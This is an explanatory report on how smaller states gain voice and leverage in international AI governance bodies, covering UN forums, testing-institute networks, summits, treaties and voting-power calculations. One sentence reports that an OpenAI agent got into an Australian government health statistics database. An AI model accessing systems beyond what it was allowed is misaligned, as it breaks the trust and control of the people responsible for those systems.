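# How smaller states gain influence over international AI governance bodies

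## The international bodies that govern AI and where smaller states stand in them

International AI governance is the work states do together to agree rules on AI, write technical standards, compare ways of testing AI systems and commission scientific assessments. No single organisation runs it. The United Nations holds a yearly dialogue on AI and has a scientific panel. Nine countries and the European Union link their AI testing institutes in a network. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty. National standards bodies negotiate technical documents. A different government has hosted an AI summit each year since 2023. Some older organisations have added AI to their other work, but most bodies that deal only with AI are less than four years old.

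The UN panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Most other governments have to deal with models that foreign companies build, so many of them want a say in the international bodies.

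### Voice, leverage and influence

Here, a smaller state is one that hosts no developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and cannot shape an international body by size alone. The group runs from microstates such as Andorra to middle powers such as Canada. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use the related category of "AI middle-power", a jurisdiction that also hosts no frontier developer but has enough of a market, regional standing or regulatory record to affect how companies deploy AI. Their threshold comes from Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral both train general-purpose models below that threshold, so one large training run could move either country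 out of the category. France is already an awkward fit among smaller states because its permanent seat on the UN Security Council gives it influence there that Canada lacks.

These states have a reason to look beyond their own parliaments. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions in twenty jurisdictions' AI rules were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument they discuss, doubts that international instruments will do better. He argues that they cannot bind a US government that treats control over its domestic AI industry as a strategic imperative, and that middle powers should work on how people deploy AI instead. Schwab and colleagues partly agree, saying that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain the frontier laboratories but can build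 the operational machinery around such treaties. This would give them less influence than writing the treaties, but it is probably easier to achieve.

A state has voice in a body when it has a formal right to speak, propose or vote there. It has bargaining leverage when it can win concessions because others would lose something if it withheld its agreement or contribution. It has influence when its action leads to a change in the body's decisions, agenda or texts that would not have happened otherwise.

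Suppose forty states vote by simple majority on a common method for testing AI models. One small state votes no, and the method passes 31 to 9. That state had a voice but did not change the result. Another small state is an observer with no vote, but it runs the only laboratory that can test models in a dozen languages the members want to cover. It offers the laboratory on condition that the method requires multilingual testing. The offer gives it leverage, and if the members add the requirement to get the laboratory, the state has influenced the method without a vote. If a majority had already planned to add the requirement, the state got what it wanted without influencing the method, though the two cases would look the same from outside.

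Even a speaking slot may not count as voice in the strict sense. When Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, addressed the Security Council on AI, he began by saying that his country was "not a member of the Security Council, obviously", according to United Nations transcripts. Singapore could put its case but had no vote on any action the Council might take.

### The main types of body

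Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how states have added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and set up new frameworks for AI alone. Companies and campaigners take part in both, but by his account states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out agreements. A seat is therefore worth having even for a government whose delegates are not the best informed.

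The broadest body is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all member states may attend. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. When the UN launched the Dialogue that September, the Washington think tank CSIS called it a milestone for multilateral AI governance in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, but noted that not all countries supported it. The first session, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired that session, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next, in New York in May 2027.

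The Dialogue is broad but has little power. In *UN AI Governance*, the advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital points out that it produces nothing binding, and that its co-chairs' summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. The Dialogue's future is also unsettled, as participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that its present mandate covers only one more session. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A smaller state that wants the Dialogue to address dangerous capabilities may therefore have to persuade its natural allies before it approaches the great powers.

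The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts, and the panel reports to the Dialogue each year. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the first report because, Tanner and colleagues write, they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Governments can still use the panel's findings to argue for rules.

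Members join the network of national institutes by invitation. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany had signed the network's founding document and looked like candidates, but the United States announced that Kenya would take the last founding place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya has a much smaller economy than either country, so economic size did not decide the choice.

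The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described it as a technical forum for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and its mission statement (2024) contains no voting rule or membership fee. The network's first guidance document, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out what a model can do, and making results comparable. AISI, the British institute, reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an open question in evaluation. This shows smaller states doing a visible share of the work, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed the guidance. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, stated that the institute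 would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The AI summits are looser still. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Governments sign non-binding declarations at them, and the New Delhi declaration had 91 signatories by late February 2026, according to ANI's *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026). The host has a good deal of say over the theme. Switzerland wants its 2027 summit in Geneva to focus on international law, and its president, Guy Parmelin, has urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not end up running AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

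Treaty bodies can bind states, but only those that choose to join. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, and it had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the treaty enters into force once five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. The EU ratified in May 2026, but it counts only toward the five because it is not a member state. A ratification by Andorra, Iceland or Liechtenstein, all listed as signatories in the Dutch government's treaty database, would count as much as one by Germany.

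A state can help bring a treaty into force without having helped write it. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven states from outside the Council of Europe at the negotiations on its AI treaty. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income members of the OECD. None came from Africa or South or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

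Standards organisations work on the technical detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI in which national standards bodies, not governments, hold the votes. The resulting standards are voluntary, but regulators and buyers often ask for them. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*, Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, argues that linked standards bring credibility and access to markets. Bilel Jamoussi of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with its own AI standards, calls standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. Both men run standards bodies and would be expected to favour them, but a vote on a testing standard does produce a text that people use.

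The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, works mainly through non-binding recommendations. These can still influence later agreements if they are adopted early. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and its definition of an AI system reappears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's treaty.

The remaining bodies are small coalitions. The G7 invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to its 2026 summit as partners. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, reached 24 signatories in June 2026, and its first pilot project involves Panama's ports and customs authorities. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to found in July. Tanner and colleagues, who give these figures, list El Salvador among the states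 that joined Pax Silica in June, less than two weeks before its ambassador chaired the UN Dialogue in Geneva. The more alert smaller states sit in several of these bodies at once.

| Body | Who belongs | How it decides | Who pays | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states; others may take part | Co-chairs summarise, with no negotiation | UN offices and agencies supply a joint secretariat | Nothing binding |
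| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts write the reports | The UN secretariat supports it | Findings, without policy advice |
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Agreement among institutes; no published voting rule | Institutes supply their own staff and work | Shared testing guidance |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | The host, with outside contributions | Non-binding declarations |
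| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU | Parties meet in a conference | Council of Europe budget; other parties add a share | Binding duties on its parties |
| OECD | Member states | Agreement of all members | Members' assessed shares, plus voluntary money | Mostly recommendations |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | One vote per participating body; two-thirds must approve | Members' fees; experts' employers | Voluntary technical standards |
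| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto | UN regular budget | Binding resolutions |

### Four kinds of contribution

The payment column mixes several kinds of contribution, and they differ mainly in who controls the resource afterwards.

Assessed contributions are compulsory membership payments set by a formula. For the UN's regular budget, the formula is based on capacity to pay, with a floor of 0.001 percent of the budget for the smallest and poorest members and a ceiling of 22 percent, which the United States owes. The membership as a whole decides how to spend this money. Voluntary contributions are whatever states choose to give beyond that, and much of the UN's AI work for poorer countries depends on them. The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue, asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing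 options" to expand AI capacity-building, as Just Security reported.

An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment that the donor restricts to a purpose it chooses, so the donor makes a spending decision that the recipient would otherwise make. For example, if Norway gave a UN agency a million dollars solely to train AI regulators in Pacific island states, the money would be earmarked. It would be voluntary but unearmarked if the agency could spend it on whatever it thought most urgent.

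In-kind contributions are anything other than money, such as staff, computing time, testing work or a site. The papers from Singapore's, Canada's and France's institutes are in-kind contributions. A summit can combine in-kind and financial contributions, since the host supplies the venue and organisers but may also take money from others. The Swiss government plans to cover the Geneva summit from its existing budget and third-party contributions, according to PTI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*.

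### What the United States and China will accept

The Security Council is the only body in the table that can bind every state. As Council president, France convened ministers on 23 September 2026 for the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

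Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices for building domestic capacity instead, The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He had already told the New Delhi summit in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In June, however, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, described continuing talks with allies about joint responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but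 sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", and warned that rival technology blocs would hold back smaller nations especially. He also asked for closer cross-border cooperation and better emergency response. This position is more favourable to bodies with wider membership, and smaller states can cite it when they press Beijing to act on it. But China is also building its own organisation, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai, and a smaller state that joins may be exchanging one dominant partner for another.

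Both countries hold a veto in the Security Council, so either can block a resolution on AI. In other bodies their strength comes from their outside options, meaning what a party can still get without an agreement. The United States hosts most of the leading developers and can choose whether to regulate them under its own law, so it loses little if a middle-sized country threatens to walk out of a negotiation. It still sent a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue and remains in the network of institutes, which suggests that it accepts technical work on testing more easily than anything that looks like regulation.

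Meanwhile, the two powers have begun to deal with each other directly. At a summit in Washington in the same week as the Council meeting, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the channel as bilateral and uses the administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

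It is unclear how much the arrangement will achieve. Earlier talks in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, although later in 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As of 17 November 2026, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, while the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human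 control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts.

AI incidents also affect countries other than the United States and China. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent belonging to the American developer OpenAI had got into a government health statistics database. Australia hosts no frontier developer. It belongs to the network of institutes and has a seat at the UN Dialogue, but the new channel, as Washington and Beijing have described it so far, would not have carried a warning to Australia.

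## Choosing a body by its decision rule

Australia cannot join a bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing, so it has to work through the bodies that admit it. Most smaller states are in the same position, and few have enough officials who know AI well to participate seriously in every body. Decision rules are a sensible first thing to compare because they determine how often a small state's vote can change a result and tend to correlate with how binding the result is.

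Most bodies use one of four decision rules. Under one state, one vote, all members count equally and a majority decides. Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they are larger or pay more. A double majority requires two kinds of majority, such as a majority of members and a majority of contributions.

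### One state, one vote: the Russian-drafted resolution

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Russian accounts, such as the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47. The draft passes on either figure because abstentions do not count towards the majority.

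Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The draft would have the Assembly oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, call for wider access for developing countries, and support the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It does not cover military uses. Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

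According to EconoTimes, the opponents gave several reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no.

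The proposal passed 79 to 57, so no single government could have changed the result. A tied proposal fails in a General Assembly committee, but to force a tie the opponents needed 11 supporters to change sides (68 to 68) or 22 abstainers to vote no (79 to 79).

As a group, though, the abstainers could have defeated the draft. Zambia said in its explanation of vote that it had abstained because nobody had secured the money developing countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. By then it was too late to bargain. If two dozen abstainers had taken this concrete and fairly cheap demand to both camps before the vote, each camp would have had some reason to meet it.

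If the full Assembly adopts the draft at the plenary meeting due in December, it will not bind any government, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like this. No company would have to share a model, and no government would have to pay for anyone's computing time. The United States, which hosts most of the companies that could provide the access the draft calls for, voted against it.

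A bigger margin doesn't help much either. The same committee approved a text on the vulnerabilities of small island states that week by 182 votes to 1, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The United States cast the only vote against, and the result gave it no new duty to help small islands.

A majority can do more when the Assembly controls what it is voting on. In February 2026 the Assembly voted on the 40 experts for its scientific panel. The American representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel as constituted and asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN. AP (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The panel, which includes two Americans, has since delivered its first report. The majority did not need Washington's cooperation because the Assembly was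 appointing people to its own panel. The states that voted yes got a working institution, though it cannot tell developers what to do.

### Consensus: the talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particularly inhumane arms, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time.

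Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but the proposal failed. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text and said that most countries supported work towards a treaty. The seven might therefore well have won a majority vote.

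The parties agreed to two more years of discussion but took on no duty to stop building, buying or using anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

Panama had the same formal veto as Russia, but the veto was very useful to Russia, which was content for nothing to happen, and of little use to Panama. Consensus protects whichever side prefers things as they are. It is therefore valuable to a smaller state that fears a bad rule, such as a testing requirement that only rich countries can afford, but a state that wants a new rule should expect a long wait. Even for blocking, small and large states are not fully equal, since a small government that holds out alone may face heavy pressure from larger ones.

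Governments that want consensus also soften texts before anyone can object. The resolution that created the UN panel and Dialogue passed without a vote in August 2025. Under an earlier version, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (a coalition of developing countries) and China, said they had shown "considerable flexibility", the UN reported. Six months later the United States demanded the vote on the panel's membership, so the softer text did not secure American support for long.

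Governments blocked by a consensus rule sometimes take the subject to a body that votes. In November 2024 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Moving to the Assembly let the draft's supporters avoid a Russian veto, but the Assembly could not bind Russia. The draft called for voluntary cooperation and asked the Secretary-General for a report focused on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons.

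Powerful states seldom accept binding decisions from a body in which they can lose a vote. When they do, they usually hold a veto or extra votes, as in the UN Security Council.

### Weighted votes and the Banzhaf index

Weighted voting can give a state a vote that never affects the outcome. The Banzhaf index measures how often a vote decides the result, which is different from the vote's share of the total. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to attack weighted voting on a county board in New York.

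The calculation starts with a list of every group of members that has enough votes to win. Each member's count is the number of those groups that would lose if that member left. The member's score is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

The best-known example is the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, for a total of 17. A decision needed 12 votes.

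Luxembourg's one vote could change the outcome only if the states already in favour had exactly 11 of the 12 votes needed. The other five states all held even numbers of votes, so those in favour could never have exactly 11.

There were 14 winning groups. The table shows how many of them needed each member.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Winning groups that needed it | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
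| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

Belgium and the Netherlands had somewhat more voting power than their share of the votes suggests, because two large states needed both of them to reach the 12 votes required. Luxembourg had almost 6 percent of the votes but no voting power.

A small change in the rule was enough to give Luxembourg influence. The 12-vote rule applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive. For other majority decisions, the treaty also required at least four members to be in favour. The three large states had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth member, which could be Luxembourg. The first enlargement in 1973 also increased Luxembourg's influence, even though its share of the votes fell to 2 of 58. The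 threshold was now 41, and four large states with 10 votes each had 40, so Luxembourg's votes could give them enough to pass a decision.

### Double majorities

The four-member requirement was a simple relative of the double majority, since it added a count of heads to a count of votes. An invented body shows what a full double majority does for a small member. Suppose it has eleven members. Two large ones pay 40 percent of the budget each, and nine small ones split the remaining 20 percent equally. The table gives the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which one member's vote decides the outcome. (This is the raw form of Banzhaf's count, before the third step.)

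| Rule | Small member's vote decides | Large member's vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, six of eleven needed | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Votes in proportion to payment, more than half needed | 13.7% | 50.0% |
| Double majority: six members and more than half of payments | 19.1% | 37.3% |
| Consensus | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If each of the eleven members has one vote, a member's vote changes the result only when exactly five of the other ten are in favour, which happens in 252 of the 1,024 combinations. If votes are proportional to payment, the two large members can win together however the small ones vote. Under the double majority, the two large members still need four small ones, and the nine small members need at least one large one because they pay too little to pass anything themselves.

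This rule is a fairly good compromise for a small state that has to accept large contributors, and a government helping to design a new body can ask for it. It mainly helps small members that act together, since six of them can block any decision, but one alone is about as easy to ignore as before.

The figure in the consensus row is tiny because one member's yes completes a consensus only when all ten others have already agreed. Yet every member can also block any decision. The index reflects how hard it is for any member to get a decision passed, but captures little of the value of being able to block one.

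The calculation also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but governments vote in blocs, as EU members do at the UN. A state between two evenly matched blocs will therefore cast the deciding vote more often than its index suggests, and a loyal member of a large bloc will do so less often. The calculation is most useful for identifying votes like Luxembourg's, which could not have been decisive under any pattern of alliances.

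### When large states can leave or act elsewhere

These percentages hold only if outvoted states stay and accept the result. In mid-1965, President Charles de Gaulle's government stopped attending Council meetings during a dispute over farm finance and the Commission's powers, with majority voting due to spread to more subjects the following January. France returned about seven months later, after the six governments had met in Luxembourg and recorded its view that, where very important interests were at stake, discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five never accepted this as law, but the Council mostly avoided majority votes for many years afterwards, so the 14.3 percent that Belgium and the Netherlands each held on paper was worth much less.

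Members can also defeat a consensus rule by leaving. In the early 1990s the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade normally decided by consensus, and many developing countries disliked proposed new rules on patents and services. The United States and the European Community joined a new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept the whole package, and ended their obligations under the old agreement. Countries that held out would have kept their say in an agreement that the two largest markets had left, and nearly all of them signed.

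The United States has openly preferred to work on AI elsewhere. When it lost the vote on the UN panel, its representative, Lauren Lovelace, refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The administration would instead support "like-minded nations working together", according to AP. Pax Silica fits that description, and the incident channel with China shows that Washington will also deal directly with a rival when it sees a need.

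The United States has also left bodies outright. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. Dwan told Goldberg that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had wider support from member states than any other UN set of AI principles. The remaining members keep their votes and will probably find it easier to agree, but they will work less with the country whose companies build most of the leading AI systems.

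Smaller states can also negotiate a treaty outside the existing body. When the parties to the conventional weapons convention could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The seven governments that lost in Geneva could try the same with autonomous weapons. They would get a binding text quickly, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay outside it, as China, Russia and the United States stayed outside the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began leaving that treaty because they wanted the option of using mines against Russia, which had never joined.

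A vote still has value. Even a great power loses something by leaving a body, and a small state can trade its vote, perhaps for aid, even if that vote never decides a result. But the vote's value depends a good deal on what the large members would lose by leaving.

### What the state can get by bargaining

The same reasoning applies to a state that brings something other than a vote. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published a simple model of two sides that can make a deal worth more than their combined outside options, meaning what each would get without the deal. The joint gain is the difference between the two. In Nash's solution, each side receives its outside option plus half the joint gain. Nash derived this from a few conditions, including that neither side should be able to do better without the other doing worse, and that two sides in identical positions should get equal shares.

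The small state from the earlier example runs the only laboratory that can test AI models in a dozen languages. Suppose a testing agreement that includes the laboratory is worth 100 in total, in whatever units the two sides care about. Without the laboratory, the other members could still have an agreement worth 80 to them. The state could instead rent its laboratory to a company and get 5.

- The outside options add up to 85, so the joint gain is 15.
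- The state gets 5 plus 7.5, which is 12.5.
- The other members get 80 plus 7.5, which is 87.5.

Now suppose a university elsewhere learns to do nearly the same tests. The other members' outside option rises to 94, the joint gain falls to 1, and the state gets 5 plus 0.5, or 5.5. The laboratory does the same work at the same cost, but the state's profit from the deal has dropped from 7.5 to 0.5 because the others can now replace the laboratory. If their outside option reached 95, there would be no joint gain left and no reason to make a deal.

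In this model the state's payoff is half of (total value + its own outside option − the other side's outside option). Each point added to the other members' outside option therefore lowers the state's payoff by half a point, and each point added to its own raises it by half a point. If the company had offered 11 for the laboratory rather than 5, the state would have got 15.5 in the original bargain, but after the university entered it would have done better to turn the other members down and take the 11.

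The model is crude. It assumes an equal split of the gain, but a state that needs money urgently might get only a fifth, which would leave it with a total of 8 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. Some economists also argue that an outside option matters only when a side could credibly take it up, and that the two sides otherwise split the whole value evenly. On that view, the other members would insist on their 80 and the state would get 20, or 6 after the university's entry. The state loses from being replaceable under all of these assumptions, though the amounts vary.

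Once a state hands over a set of test questions, the others have most of what they wanted from it and can do better without its cooperation than before. A state that runs the tests every year can still withhold future rounds. Either way, it does better to settle what it will get in return before it delivers.

A veto in a consensus body gives a small state a lot of influence if the other members have nowhere else to make their deal, but little if they can soon sign it among themselves. Governments sometimes overrate a veto because they consider the decision rule but not the other members' alternatives.

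### Questions to ask before investing in a body

A government can answer most of these from public records and a few conversations with other delegations.

- **Does it want to stop something or get something adopted?** For stopping things, consensus is best. For getting things adopted, it's better to be in a body that votes, even if the text is weaker.
- **Who has to act after the decision, and did they agree to it?** The Assembly could set up its own scientific panel over American objections. It cannot give developing countries access to American models that way. Voluntary technical standards fall somewhere between.
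- **In how many recent decisions would one more vote have changed the result?** In the General Assembly the answer is nearly always none. The network of AI testing institutes has no published voting rule, so there a government would have to ask whose drafts ended up in the guidance.
- **Which other members would join it in blocking, and are there enough of them?** Two dozen of the states that abstained on the Russian draft could have defeated it. That takes somebody to organise them well before the vote.
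- **Where could the largest members take the subject instead?** If they already have a smaller forum for it, the formal rules in the big one matter less. It may be worth more to get into the smaller forum, even without a vote.
- **How long would others need to replace what the state offers?** If the answer is a few months, the state should bargain now or offer something else. A laboratory that took ten years to build gives it more time.
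- **What will it do if it gets nothing?** Having somewhere else to go improves the state's terms, and it also makes it easier to stop. The autonomous weapons talks are in their thirteenth year. A government that sets a review date when it joins can at least decide deliberately whether to stay for two more.

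## Getting a seat by nomination, invitation or hosting

The UN Dialogue is open to every member state, so a government only needs to find someone to send. Places on expert panels, in the network of testing institutes and at summits are scarcer, and the criteria for admission vary considerably.

### Nomination to an expert panel

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, ran an open call for the 40 places on the UN's scientific panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates applied as individuals, in English, for an unpaid three-year post, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, and he recommended 40 names to the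 General Assembly.

Governments could also nominate people, but a nomination did not guarantee a seat. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that set up the panel, required Guterres to give nominations from member states "due consideration" and to pick no more than two people of the same nationality. Negotiators kept changing both provisions. In June 2025, the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), had the clause on nominations but no limit by nationality. Another June draft from the United Nations (2025) added the limit. The 17 July draft from the United Nations (2025) had neither, and limited only how many members could share an affiliation. The text the Assembly adopted on 26 August included both the nominations clause and the nationality limit.

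Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute behind these changes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in choosing experts and some say in guiding the panel, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides had a point. Governments help set the questions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and approve its summaries, which makes them more willing to accept its findings. But each of its assessments takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI panel on that schedule would publish its first findings in about 2032, when few people would still be using the models it had studied.

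The limit on members per nationality probably did more for smaller states than the clause on nominations. Without it, Guterres could have filled much of the list by choosing Americans and Chinese people on expertise alone. Instead, the United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states |
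|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |

(The table counts the United States in the Western group, as the UN does for elections.)

The Western group's share of panel seats is well over twice its share of the UN's membership. Panel members also live in fewer places than their nationalities suggest. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis, Missouri. So a country of about 50,000 people can have a strong candidate without an AI laboratory if its officials know which citizens work in the field abroad and encourage them to apply.

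In February 2026 the Assembly approved all 40 names on the list in a single vote, 117 to 2. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, a Russian nominee who is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. It could not vote against him alone. A government with doubts about a candidate had to raise them before Guterres settled the list. The same will be true when the members' terms end in February 2029, if the Assembly keeps the panel and its present rules.

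The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so no government can instruct them, including one that nominated them. They have to disclose financial and professional interests that might affect their judgement. The UN does not review or approve their findings. The government of Saint Kitts and Nevis could ask for the next report to cover hurricane forecasting, but Ottley would be free to ignore the request.

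Governments have a formal channel to the panel, even if none of their nationals are members. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs hear views from the whole Assembly. States can also make requests outside this channel. At the February vote, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and in November the panel published a brief on that subject. But most developing countries wanted the same thing, so it is hard to credit China with the brief.

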